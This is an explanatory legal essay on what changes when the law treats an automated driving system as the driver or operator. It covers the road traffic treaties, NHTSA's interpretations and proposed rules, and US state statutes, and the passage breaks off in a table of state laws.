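# What changes when the law makes an AI system the legal driver or operator

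## What does the law expect of a driver, and why was software a problem?

Road traffic law governs how vehicles move on public roads, who may drive them, and what happens after someone breaks a rule or hurts somebody. Most of its rules are addressed to the driver, whom some traffic codes call the operator. In *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, the legal scholar Vellinga (2019) counted the word "driver" more than 140 times in the 56 articles of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The treaty requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. For about a century, hardly anyone needed to ask what a driver was, because it was the human holding the wheel.

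With an automated driving system (ADS), that assumption no longer holds. An ADS is the hardware and software that together carry out the whole real-time driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there. While the system is on, a car can travel with no human driving it, and sometimes with nobody in it. Since 2016 some lawmakers have responded with a designation, a legal provision that treats the ADS as the driver for stated purposes. Others have given the role, or what remains of it, to a company or a human.

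### One word, several jobs

A 2018 consultation paper by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, the public bodies that propose law reform in Great Britain, sorted a driver's legal obligations into six groups. Drivers must hold a licence. They must be fit to drive, which includes not having drunk too much alcohol, and must not be distracted, for example by a hand-held phone. They must compensate people they hurt by falling below the standard of care owed to other road users, and must carry insurance to cover that compensation. They can also commit criminal offences through the driving itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving, and offences unrelated to how they steer or brake, such as driving without insurance, neglecting maintenance, failing to report an accident or letting a child ride without a seat belt.

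The driver has two more roles. A police officer at the roadside talks to the driver, who can produce papers, explain what happened and take the ticket. For car designers, the driver also defines a place in the car, the seat from which someone must be able to reach the controls.

These jobs look like one thing because one human has always done them all. Even so, courts have had trouble deciding who is driving. The English test is whether someone uses the driver's controls to direct the movement of the car. In *R v MacDonagh*, a police officer told a disqualified motorist to move his car, and he pushed it with his feet on the road, his shoulder against the door pillar and one hand on the steering wheel. The court held that he was not driving. In *McArthur v Valentine*, five Scottish judges held that a drunk man who did much the same thing was driving. Another English court, in *Burgoyne v Phillips*,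 found that a drunk man had driven a car that rolled thirty feet with its steering locked. According to Vellinga, a passenger in the Netherlands who pulls the handbrake becomes the driver for that moment. In England, a passenger who briefly grabbed the wheel did not become the driver.

The two Commissions concluded that courts decide such cases pragmatically, considering the policy behind each offence. This makes the meaning of "driver" quite flexible. But in every one of these cases the possible driver was a person within arm's reach of the controls, and it is not obvious that the word can apply when a car has no such person.

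### Three bodies of law

The word "driver" has different functions in different parts of the law. Traffic rules regulate behaviour on the road, such as stopping at a red light, giving way and driving with due care. Vehicle safety standards regulate the machine and apply to its manufacturer. Liability law decides who pays for harm. These areas are connected, since a breach of a traffic rule can help to establish a claim for damages, as Vellinga notes, but they have different authors and methods of enforcement. In the United States, the division also follows the levels of government. AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, a handbook from the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, describes vehicle design as a federal responsibility, and licensing and the rules of the road as state responsibilities.

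The law divides responsibility for brakes between manufacturers and drivers. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) point out that detailed technical rules bind the firms that design, make and fit brakes, but don't require them to ensure that anyone uses the brakes at the right moment. That is the driver's responsibility, and the driver need not know how brakes work. Technical standards are precise enough for engineers to follow without much interpretation, whereas rules for drivers use deliberately vague phrases such as "due care and attention", because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen on a road. Following these rules takes common sense and some knowledge of the social world.

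Vehicle standards also refer to drivers, but mostly as a physical presence in the vehicle. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the US federal braking standard, which dates from 1995, requires a foot pedal because its drafters assumed a human driver. A tyre standard requires a placard on the "driver's side", which the National Law Review (2026) reports is awkward for some vehicles with an ADS. For such rules, the federal regulations published by GovInfo define the driver as the occupant who sits immediately behind the steering control.

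Problems of this sort are tedious to fix, but they are not fundamental. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal standards, proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances (*Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). These vehicles don't need a pedal for a human foot, but they still need to stop in time to protect whoever is in front of them. Ten years earlier, NHTSA had already interpreted "driver" in some of its standards to mean the self-driving system. Commenting on that interpretation, Vellinga seems right that technical regulations usually treat the driver as a passive object, such as someone who must be able to see a warning light, whereas traffic law gives the driver rights and obligations.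 Substituting software for a human is therefore much easier in technical regulations than in traffic law.

An ADS also falls on both sides of the old line between equipment and driving, because it is part of the vehicle and determines how the vehicle behaves, as the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales noted near the start of their 2022 final report. The law used to get cars to stop at crossings by setting standards for brakes and licensing the humans who used them. Without a human driver, the old technical standards still ensure that the car is able to stop, but they don't ensure that it does.

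### Where assistance ends and automated driving begins

Not every car that steers itself has an ADS. The usual terms come from the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
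| 1 | Handles either steering or speed | Drives, doing the rest |
| 2 | Handles steering and speed together | Drives, watching the road and supervising |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task in set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Performs the whole task in all conditions | Nothing |

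The important legal line is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the system only assists the driver. The car may hold its lane and keep its distance for an hour, but a human still has to watch the road and is the driver. At Level 3 and above, the system is an ADS and does the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. A domain might include motorways in daylight at under 60 kilometres an hour but exclude snow.

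The distinction matters because people are poor at the job that Level 2 leaves them. Research that the two Commissions reviewed in 2018 found that passive monitoring is harder than active driving for many people, and that after a period without incidents they come to trust the machine even when told not to. Level 3 is the hardest case to classify, because the human may stop watching the road but must still respond to the system's alerts.

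A level records what the designers intended, and SAE itself accepts that no complete set of tests can verify it. According to the comments to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model statute for US states, it follows that an automated driving system that fails is still an automated driving system. The level is therefore no evidence that a system drives well, and the British Commissions declined to tie their own legal threshold to it. A level also applies to a feature of the car rather than to the whole car. One vehicle may have a motorway feature that needs a human ready to take over and a parking feature that needs nobody, so who is driving can change in the middle of a trip.

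### Why the software did not fit

Suppose an ADS is on, inside its domain, and runs a red light. Vellinga considers whether the driver was the passenger, the manufacturer or the system itself. The passenger chose the destination but made no moment-to-moment decisions about speed or direction. The manufacturer shaped those decisions, but months beforehand and from a distance, and it cannot hold a driving permit or be in a fit physical and mental condition, as the treaties require of drivers. The system made every relevant decision on the spot, which is what driving has always meant, but it does not meet the treaty definition, which requires a driver to be a person.

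A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, own assets, sue and be sued. Humans qualify, and so do companies and public bodies. The Uniform Law Commission's definition covers individuals, estates, businesses and government agencies. A company has no body or mind, but it can have a bank account and send a lawyer to court. Software can perform the driving task, perhaps very well, but it owns nothing, no authority can collect a fine from it, and no judge can summon it.

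Legislatures could create an electronic person, as they created the company. Vellinga mentions that the European Parliament has discussed the idea for robots. But legal personality would not give the software any money, so someone would still have to fund it before it could pay a fine or damages.

Legislatures have a lighter tool, the deeming provision, which requires courts and officials to treat something as true whether or not it is. Suppose a lease provides that a letter from the landlord counts as received two days after posting. The notice period then starts to run even if the tenant is abroad and has not opened the letter. The clause fixes a date so that the parties need not argue about one. It has no effect beyond that, so if the tenant were later accused of lying about the letter's contents, the clause would not prove that the tenant knew them.

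A designation works in the same way. Many US vehicle codes forbid leaving a vehicle unattended, and a court might read such a rule as a ban on empty cars. If a statute provides that the ADS counts as the driver, that objection no longer applies. Whether that provision also determines who pays a speeding fine depends on the purposes the legislature wrote into it and on the other provisions around it. Vellinga worries that treating the system as the driver leaves open who is responsible for what the driver does.

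It is harder to say whether software can be careless. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules in computer logic, treats negligence as neglect or inattention, mental stances that one can ascribe only to human minds. Taken strictly, that would mean an ADS can never be negligent, however badly it drives. This seems too strict for civil claims. A court can compare what the car did with what a competent human driver would have done, as the same paper goes on to suggest, without deciding whether software pays attention. The two Commissions' 2022 report similarly defines a "fault accident" as one for which a human driver would have been liable. The comparison can establish whether the driving was at fault but not who the defendant should be, and it is of little use where an offence depends on what somebody knew or intended.

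Other modes of transport separated these roles long ago. Under the international rules of the air, two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right. The rule is addressed to the aircraft, but the pilot-in-command is responsible for compliance, whether or not that pilot is touching the controls. Vellinga uses this to distinguish performing the driving task from being responsible for its performance. Road law never needed the distinction, because the human driver steered, had the body that the fitness rules are about, and paid any fine. When an ADS steers, a company can pay the fine, but neither has a body to which the fitness rules could apply.

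An ADS taking over affects the parts of the driver's role differently. The speed limit still applies, and the car must keep to it. Some rules no longer serve a purpose. McLachlan and colleagues ask whether a car whose sensors face directly backwards still needs mirrors, or a rule about using them. The licence is a test of competence, and software could conceivably take a driving test too, but AAMVA advises states against requiring one for now, partly because nobody has settled what to test and how. A few duties no longer have anyone to carry them out. McLachlan and colleagues ask who, when there is no driver, inherits any duty to make sure that children wear their seat belts. The car could be built not to move until the belts are fastened, or the nearest adult passenger could take over the duty, and a legislature has to choose.

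Someone also has to make sure that the driver obeys the rules. This was hardly a separate duty while humans drove, because drivers had to see to it themselves. With an ADS, someone else has to make the system follow the rules beforehand, through its design, testing and updates. That obligation is different from paying when the system breaks the rules. The brake maker never had it, and the software cannot be held to it. When a machine takes over the driving, which parts of the driver's role pass to it, and which need a responsible entity, meaning a human or company that the state can fine, sue, give orders to or strip of permission because of what the system does?

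## How did the road traffic treaties come to accept a vehicle with no human driver?

Many national traffic codes are based on two treaties, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. A country that joins either treaty must bring its traffic rules into line with it, and in return the other members admit its vehicles and drivers. Before a legislature could decide who should be responsible for an automated driving system (ADS), it therefore had to ask whether its treaty allowed a car to operate without a human driver.

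Article 8 of both the Geneva and Vienna treaties requires a moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it. Bryant Walker Smith's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020) counted 133 countries that had joined at least one treaty: 52 only Geneva, 34 only Vienna, and 47 both. The United States and Japan have joined only the Geneva treaty. The Vienna treaty has since grown from 81 members to 91, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* page.

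The treaties' definitions of "driver" don't help much. A driver is any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals, including cattle and pack animals. In 1949 the French delegate objected that this did not define the word at all. Vellinga recounts that the French text of the Geneva treaty therefore adds anyone who has "effective control" of the vehicle.

### The first amendment: help for a human driver

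Carmakers ran into the control rule first. Some assistance systems can brake or steer on their own, and it was unclear whether a human driver was still "able to control" a car that might act against her wishes. In 2013 OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed wording that would accept such systems within limits (GlobalAutoRegs, *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*). The UN notified the members of an amendment on 23 September 2014 and expected it to take effect in spring 2016 if nobody objected (GlobalAutoRegs, *Autonomous Driving*). It took effect in 2016 as paragraph 5bis of Article 8.

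Paragraph 5bis covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". It deems such a system compatible with the control rule if the system meets the international technical rules on how vehicles are built, equipped and used, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Electronic stability control, for example, brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. If it meets the UN rules, it is compatible even if the driver cannot override it. A new kind of lane-keeping system that no UN rule covers is compatible if the driver can turn it off.

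The first case requires no off switch, but it did not let in cars with nobody in them, because paragraph 5bis deals with the ability to control a vehicle and does not change the separate rule that the vehicle must have a driver. A Level 2 car fits the treaty easily because its human supervises it. A Level 3 car is harder to fit, because its human may look away from the road, and since 2006 the treaty has discouraged drivers from doing anything besides driving. How strongly it does so depends on the language. Smith points out that drivers "shall minimize" other activities in English, "must avoid" them in French and "should avoid" them in Russian. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that looks after both treaties, nevertheless identified circumstances in 2017 in which drivers could do other things.

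In the amendment, the members kept the old rule and agreed on conditions under which they would treat it as met. Smith describes this technique as a helpful model for what came next.

### Article 34bis, phrase by phrase

Eight countries, including France, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia, used the same technique for the driver rule. Their text and explanation are in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which houses the Global Forum. The Forum adopted the proposal in September 2020, and the new Article 34bis took effect on 14 July 2022.

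The article begins with "the requirement that every moving vehicle" shall have a driver, which refers only to the first paragraph of Article 8. The treaty's other provisions, including those on overtaking, giving way and fitness to drive, stay the same.

The requirement that a vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" for automated vehicles. The sponsors could have proposed abolishing the requirement for these vehicles, but they preferred to keep it and treat it as met, which they thought respected the substance of the treaty. Like the clause about the landlord's letter, this provision settles only whether the requirement is met, so nobody has to find a driver in the car or pretend that a particular person or thing is one.

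The next words are "while the vehicle is using an automated driving system", so a car whose ADS is switched off still needs a human driver. If the system hands back control at a motorway exit, the ordinary rule applies again. The amendment also added a definition, close to the usual one, under which an ADS carries out, "on a sustained basis", *all* the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle. The word "all" excludes assistance systems, which the sponsors expressly leave to paragraph 5bis. Choosing the destination is not one of the real-time functions, so a passenger can do it while the ADS still performs all of them. An earlier French version translated "sustained" as "ininterrompue" (uninterrupted), which might have raised doubts about whether the definition covered a system that drives for only part of a trip. The sponsors changed it to "prolongée" (prolonged).

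The system must also comply with two sets of rules. The first set is the country's own technical regulations on vehicles and parts, and any international ones it has accepted. The sponsors wanted this requirement to work both where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and where the manufacturer certifies it. This set includes a UN technical regulation for fully automated vehicles, which will take effect in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

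The second set is "domestic legislation governing operation", which each country writes for itself and can make as demanding as it likes. According to the British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, countries can use this legislation to ensure that "the duties normally placed on a driver are still fulfilled". The treaty doesn't list those duties or set a minimum standard for the domestic law.

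The word "complies" creates a difficulty when an ADS with every necessary approval runs a red light. If ordinary traffic rules count as legislation governing operation, the system is not complying at that moment, so on a literal reading the car has no driver. Every traffic offence by an ADS would then also breach the driver requirement. It seems more sensible to read the condition as referring to the terms on which a country permits the system to operate, but the article leaves this open.

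The last sentence limits the effect to the territory of the country whose technical and operating rules apply.

Article 34bis is a deeming provision, but it does not make the ADS a driver. The definition of a driver in force since July 2022, published on the Dutch government's legal database Overheid.nl, is still "any person who drives". The article gives the system no duties and does not identify a manufacturer, owner or passenger who must answer for it.

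The rules on overtaking show the gap this leaves. Article 11 of the Vienna treaty requires "drivers overtaking" to do so on the proper side, but when an ADS overtakes, there may be no driver for the rule to bind. Another paragraph of the same article forbids a vehicle to overtake another vehicle that is approaching a pedestrian crossing, unless the overtaking vehicle is going slowly enough to stop. Vellinga uses this paragraph to show that the treaty could address all its rules to vehicles, as the rules of the air are addressed to aircraft, and proposes that a person or company should then be responsible for compliance. Article 34bis did neither of these things, but removed an obstacle and left the rest to national law. Some countries have since filled the gap by naming a company or a human.

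### A car crosses the border

Suppose countries A and B both belong to the Vienna treaty. A has approved an ADS for its motorways and has a law on how people may use it. B has no such law. A woman is travelling from A to B in a car with a steering wheel, and she is reading while the ADS drives.

In A, the treaty's driver requirement counts as met, and she may read if A's law allows it. Once she crosses into B, she can no longer rely on Article 34bis. The simplest solution is for her to put the book away and drive, as any foreign driver with an ordinary licence may. If she instead leaves the system on and supervises it, B could treat her as the driver and the system as assistance that she can switch off, which paragraph 5bis accepts. If she goes on reading, it is hard to argue that she is driving, and B has no law under which the system could satisfy the requirement in her place. If the car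 is empty, nobody can take over, and B has good grounds for stopping it.

B does not have to stop the car, though. The sponsors explained that the border clause prevents one country's decision from forcing another either to accept automated vehicles or to take action against them. If B's government believes the treaty has always allowed such vehicles, it could let the car in. The outcome therefore depends partly on how B's officials interpret a sentence written in 1968.

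Now suppose B passes a law that, unlike A's, requires a human to supervise each vehicle remotely. The car has to meet B's conditions, however thoroughly A has tested it. This departs from the usual arrangement under the road traffic treaties, which exist partly so that vehicles and drivers can move between countries. B still admits the car and recognises the woman's licence, but A's permission for the ADS does not apply there.

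### Why the Geneva treaty kept its old wording

If Japan replaces B in the example, Article 34bis does not apply, because Japan never joined the Vienna Convention. The Geneva Convention still has the driver rule and the control rule of 1949, with no amendment equivalent to paragraph 5bis or Article 34bis.

One reason is that the two treaties have different amendment procedures. An amendment to the Vienna treaty is accepted automatically unless at least a third of the members reject it or ask for a conference within twelve months of the UN circulating it. With the 81 members that Smith counted in 2020, blocking automatic acceptance would have taken 27 countries. An amendment to the Geneva treaty needs two thirds of the members to actively accept it, which on Smith's count meant 66 out of 99. Members have proposed amendments to the Geneva treaty over the years but have never adopted one.

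Many Geneva members also did not want to amend their treaty, because they thought it already allowed automated driving. Other countries thought a change to the Vienna treaty was essential. The two treaties have nearly identical driver rules, so if the Vienna rule had to change before software could drive, the Geneva rule presumably forbade it too. A country in both treaties might have to argue that the same car had a driver under one and no driver under the other.

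Some members tried to avoid this by arguing that the Geneva treaty no longer binds a country that has joined both treaties. But the Vienna treaty replaces the older one only between its own members. The United Kingdom, which belongs to both, can rely on the Vienna treaty in its dealings with other Vienna members, but its obligations to Japan still come from the 1949 Geneva treaty. Other members suggested a new treaty. Some of those who wanted an amendment hinted that, without a timely decision, they might leave the Vienna treaty and rejoin with a reservation, a declaration that a particular rule does not bind them.

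The phrase "deemed to be satisfied" in Article 34bis suits both countries that think the amendment changed the law and those that think it confirmed existing law. Smith calls this deliberate ambiguity, and values it because it let the Forum stop arguing over whether automated vehicles are legal and turn to the conditions for operating them safely.

In its memorandum, the British government describes the amendment as "merely clarificatory" and maintains that both treaties were already flexible enough to allow automated vehicles. It also reports that the Geneva members were not pressing to amend their text. Britain had a practical interest in this reading because, when the Department for Transport wrote the memorandum, the Vienna treaty did not apply to the Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories. Automated vehicles there had to comply with the Geneva treaty and an older one from 1926.

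### Who could be the driver under the 1949 text?

Smith distinguishes three readings of the old rules. On the strictest, a driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate, so at least some automated vehicles have no driver. On a looser reading, a human who can choose the destination or tell the car to stop counts as a driver, so every automated vehicle can have one. On the third, the driver rules don't apply to automated driving because the treaties' drafters never contemplated it. Smith expects the strict reading to appeal more to civil-law countries that have copied the Vienna rules into their own codes, and the other two to appeal more to common-law countries that are party to the Geneva treaty, with exceptions in both groups.

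Vellinga defends the strict reading of both treaties. National case law treats driving as operating the controls with immediate effect on speed or direction. Someone who summons a car after shopping does not do this, so Vellinga concludes that a Level 4 or 5 vehicle has no driver in the treaties' sense.

Vellinga then considers an argument close to Smith's looser reading. If the start button counts as one of the car's controls, the person who presses it is the driver, and no amendment is needed. But this makes users responsible for manoeuvres they did not choose. It also subjects them to the rules on licences and fitness, which serve little purpose when they have no driving to do. One reply is that by pressing the button, users accept whatever the system does. Vellinga doubts that this justifies holding them responsible, and her doubt seems right for a passenger who cannot judge how the software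 will behave.

Vellinga prefers a form of imputation, a rule that counts the act of one actor or thing as the act of a legal person. Her model is the Dutch doctrine of *functioneel daderschap*, under which a company can commit an offence through someone else's conduct. The Dutch Supreme Court explained the doctrine in a 2003 case about the unlawful use of manure on land that a company managed. Conduct may count as the company's own if it took place within the company's sphere. Relevant circumstances include whether someone was working for the company's benefit, whether the conduct was part of its normal business or useful to it, and whether the company had power over the conduct and accepted it. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct also counts as accepting it.

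The manufacturer of an ADS chooses the sensors and software, and decides to put the vehicle on the road with whatever flaws it has. Vellinga argues that the system's driving can therefore count as the manufacturer's, even if the software keeps learning after sale. If the vehicle overtook on the wrong side, the manufacturer would have committed the offence. The treaties would only have to drop their definition of a driver as a person. She concedes that heavy fines might discourage useful new technology, and that some countries have no comparable doctrine for treating the driving as the manufacturer's.

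Vellinga's reading fits the wording better. The text requires drivers to be physically and mentally fit, which implies a human who does the driving, and it is hard to regard somebody waiting outside a supermarket as that human. But a treaty's members also shape its meaning by what they do under it and what they let others do. Smith observes that if automated driving becomes common, that could itself become a strong argument that it is lawful. This may well be how the question is settled for the Geneva members.

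This leaves the Geneva members with less guidance than the Vienna members. Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention makes acceptance depend on technical and operating rules. A Geneva member that finds the 1949 rules inapplicable can accept a vehicle with no human driver without any such condition in the treaty, though it can impose conditions at home. Neither route settles who is responsible. Smith suggests that the companies that supervise and update these systems will in a sense be driving the vehicles, a view close to Vellinga's, which focuses on the manufacturer.

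### The instrument that was due in 2023

In 2018 the UN's Global Forum adopted a non-binding resolution recommending, among other things, that an automated driving system should comply with traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger. A separate group of experts then set out to draft a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. According to UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022), the group planned to choose the type of instrument by December 2022 and draft a first set of provisions by May 2023, though it allowed for delay.

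The delay was long. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninth session* (2024) shows that in December 2024 the group was preparing to resume its discussion of the term "Driver", the human roles that remain while an ADS drives, and traffic rules written as duties on drivers. Article 34bis had left much the same questions open. By then the group had gone through both conventions line by line, with Sweden and the United Kingdom presenting the work, but the agenda mentions no draft articles. The Forum asked for more time, and UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-seventh Session* (2024) invited the Forum's parent committee to consider extending the group's mandate to June 2027.

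It is less clear what the drafting group did next. A timetable in the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a session for 8 December 2025. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026), dated the following month, does not mention the group, and the reports up for approval include none from it. The agenda describes a new informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic, which is handling requests that the parent committee made in 2025. The work seems to have at least partly moved there, although the agenda does not record the drafting group's closure. None of these papers contains a proposed rule on whether the ADS, a company or a human should fill the driver's role. Japan, Switzerland and the United States chair the new group. In Japan and the United States, the 1949 text still applies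 and Article 34bis does not.

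## What do US federal and state law say when they make the system the driver?

American officials took up the question without waiting for the treaty bodies, and split it between federal and state law. NHTSA, the federal regulator, interprets "driver" in the standards on how manufacturers build vehicles, while each state decides who the driver is under its own traffic laws. Where a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may regulate the same aspect only with an identical standard, as NHTSA points out in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). A state can therefore make the software the operator of a car, but it cannot excuse the car from a federal requirement to have a brake pedal. NHTSA's interpretation of "driver" also does not determine who is responsible for running a red light.

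### What Google asked for

In 2015 Google was developing a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The company thought such controls could make the car less safe, because passengers might use them to override the software. That November it wrote to NHTSA to ask how the federal standards applied. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Google had to work out for itself what to certify. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but tests them afterwards using fixed procedures. Many standards require manufacturers to put something where the driver can see or reach it. The regulations define the driver as the occupant behind the steering control, and Google's car had no such occupant.

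Google suggested three ways NHTSA could interpret "driver" for this car. NHTSA could treat the term as meaningless, so that rules mentioning a driver would not apply. It could treat the self-driving system as the driver. Or it could treat the front left seat as the driver's position, whether or not the person in it could control anything. Google wanted different interpretations for different provisions, so it attached one list for which the software should be the driver and another for which the driver should be the person in the front left seat. For example, the software would operate the turn signals, while a passenger would see the low tyre pressure warning.

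In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver for the provisions on both lists, except a few where "driver's side" simply meant the left side of the car. The agency reasoned that no occupant could meet the definition of a driver, because even someone who found the steering mechanism and sat right behind it could not drive the car. It considered it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was driving, which was the software.

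NHTSA's reading stretches the definition, since software is not an occupant and does not sit. The definition combines a place in the car with a function, and NHTSA kept only the function. Google's suggestion that "driver" had no meaning here was arguably closer to the text, but it would have removed every rule that mentions a driver, including rules that protect passengers. Because NHTSA treated the software as the driver, those rules still applied, and Google had to show that its car met them.

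NHTSA also classified the software as motor vehicle equipment, so under federal law the software in Google's design was both the driver and a part of the car. The manufacturer remained responsible for certifying the car and for any safety defects, and the software acquired no duties of its own. Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called the interpretation "significant" but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards, IndustryWeek reported. NHTSA reserved the right to change or revoke the interpretation, which applied only to the design Google had described.

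### Why naming the driver did not settle the matter

NHTSA warned that defining the driver as the software "does not end the inquiry or determine the result". Google still had to show that the software met standards written for a human, and NHTSA needed some way to check.

The brake standard, No. 135, requires that a car's ordinary brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its software would apply the brakes electronically and stop the car as well as the standard required. NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver for this rule, but the car had no foot control, so it failed the standard regardless of who or what was driving. NHTSA wrote that an interpretation can explain a regulation but cannot contradict its clear language. Google would need an exemption, or the agency would have to amend the standard.

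Standard No. 101, on controls and displays, requires certain warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. A warning might count as visible to software once the software receives an electronic signal. NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver under this standard too, but it had no test for whether software could "see" a warning and had not decided what "visible to" would mean for software. Because the agency could not confirm a certification from Google that its car complied, it would not treat the car as compliant until it had written a standard and a test. The same problem affected the rules on mirrors and rear-view cameras, whose tests refer to the position of the driver's eyes.

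NHTSA had a reasonable defence for reading "occupant" to include a computer but not "foot control" to include an electronic signal, though the two readings may seem inconsistent. Nobody in Google's car fitted the definition of a driver, so NHTSA had to either apply the word "driver" in a new way or not apply it at all. The pedal requirement, by contrast, had an obvious meaning, and the car plainly did not meet it.

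Naming the software as the driver changed the result for a few provisions. NHTSA had previously read the lighting standard as forbidding hazard lights to flash unless the driver turned them on. When the software is the driver, hazard lights that it turns on meet this condition. Another standard requires a seat for the driver, which the software does not need.

Some of the old rules protected the person in the driver's seat by referring to "the driver", so they no longer clearly protected that person once the software was read as the driver. For example, one standard requires a seat belt warning for the driver, which protects nobody if the driver is software. NHTSA recommended, but did not require, that Google sound a warning whenever the car was ready to move and anyone aboard had not buckled up. It also encouraged Google to warn passengers of faults in the stability control system, so that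 they could decide not to ride.

### From interpretation to rulemaking

NHTSA amends a standard through a rulemaking, publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final rule. It asked for comments on barriers to automated vehicles in 2018 and on testing cars without manual controls in 2019. In 2022 it updated 13 standards on protecting people in crashes but left the pedal requirement in place. General Motors stopped work on its Origin vehicle in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty over its lack of manual controls, according to Transport Topics.

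The 2022 rule introduced the term "manually operated driving controls," on which the later proposals depend. These are controls that let an occupant steer the vehicle or change its speed in real time. They count if they are within the occupant's reach, even if nobody is using them. Most of NHTSA's recent proposals make exceptions for vehicles with an ADS and no such controls. An inspector can tell whether a car qualifies by looking inside it, without deciding who or what is driving. Under these proposals, a car with a steering wheel would still have to meet the old requirements, even if the ADS drove it every day.

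The rule on gear displays shows how the approach has changed. One standard requires cars to display the selected gear in view of the driver. In 2016 NHTSA agreed that the driver in this rule was Google's software, which implied that the car had to display the gear to the same software that had selected it. In March 2026 the agency proposed dropping this requirement for cars without manual controls. The display exists to stop human drivers from selecting the wrong gear, and no human selects the gear in these cars. A companion proposal (NHTSA, 2026) would also let these cars omit systems for keeping the windscreen clear, since nobody needs to look through it to drive.

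Besides removing the pedal, the June 2026 braking proposal would require onboard systems to activate the brakes, according to Sidley, so a manufacturer could not rely on a command from outside the vehicle. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. In 2016 NHTSA interpreted the requirement for that light as meant to inform the software. It now believes passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle, which seems the better view.

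NHTSA has taken no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. Its brake proposal also would not test whether the ADS brakes at the right moment in traffic. For now, the agency intends to address unsafe driving by an ADS through its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period on the proposal to 26 August.

On 23 October the agency also proposed changes to the lighting standard, Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. The changes would let manufacturers fit cyan lamps to show that an ADS is driving, and would let the system control the turn signals and hazard lights. This brought the number of standards with pending proposals to six. None of the six changes was final in early December 2026, though NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told a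 recent workshop that he hoped to issue final rules soon, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

Meanwhile, the old rules still bind manufacturers. In September NHTSA asked Tesla why it had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without first obtaining an exemption. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, and IT之家 found no news since. NHTSA's letter to Google would probably not help Tesla much, because NHTSA limited it to Google's design and decided there that having software as the driver did not satisfy the pedal rule.

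The July 2026 federal agenda covers ten standards, including those on mirrors and stability control, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It does not include the standard on controls and displays, so NHTSA has not announced a general answer on what "visible to" means when the driver is software. The agenda also includes developing tests of how well an ADS drives, but NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule. That entry refers to areas where the ADS would be the "sole driver", so the agency still uses "driver" as it did in 2016.

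### Whom the states name

A driverless car's legal operator can change when the car crosses a state line. Suppose a car drives itself from Dallas to Atlanta with nobody in it. In Texas, the operator is the owner of the automated driving system (ADS), under the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*. In Alabama, the operator is the ADS itself, under the Alabama Code's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024). In Georgia, the operator is whoever caused the car to travel with the ADS engaged.

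South Dakota's statute *Automated driving system* (2024) makes the system the driver and holds the vehicle's owner responsible for the system's violations. Colorado's statute *Automated driving systems* does not name an operator. The Uniform Law Commission's model act gives the role to a company that has registered for it.

| Text | Driver or operator | Operative words | Who answers for a violation |
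|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | ADS, on three conditions | "shall be deemed to be the operator" | Not stated |
| Florida | ADS, when engaged | "shall be deemed to be the operator" | Not stated |
| Michigan | ADS, when engaged | "shall be considered the driver or operator" | Not stated in this provision |
| Tennessee | ADS, if people use it reasonably and as instructed | "shall be considered the driver or operator" | Not stated |
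| South Dakota | ADS, when engaged | "is the driver and operator" | Owner of the vehicle |
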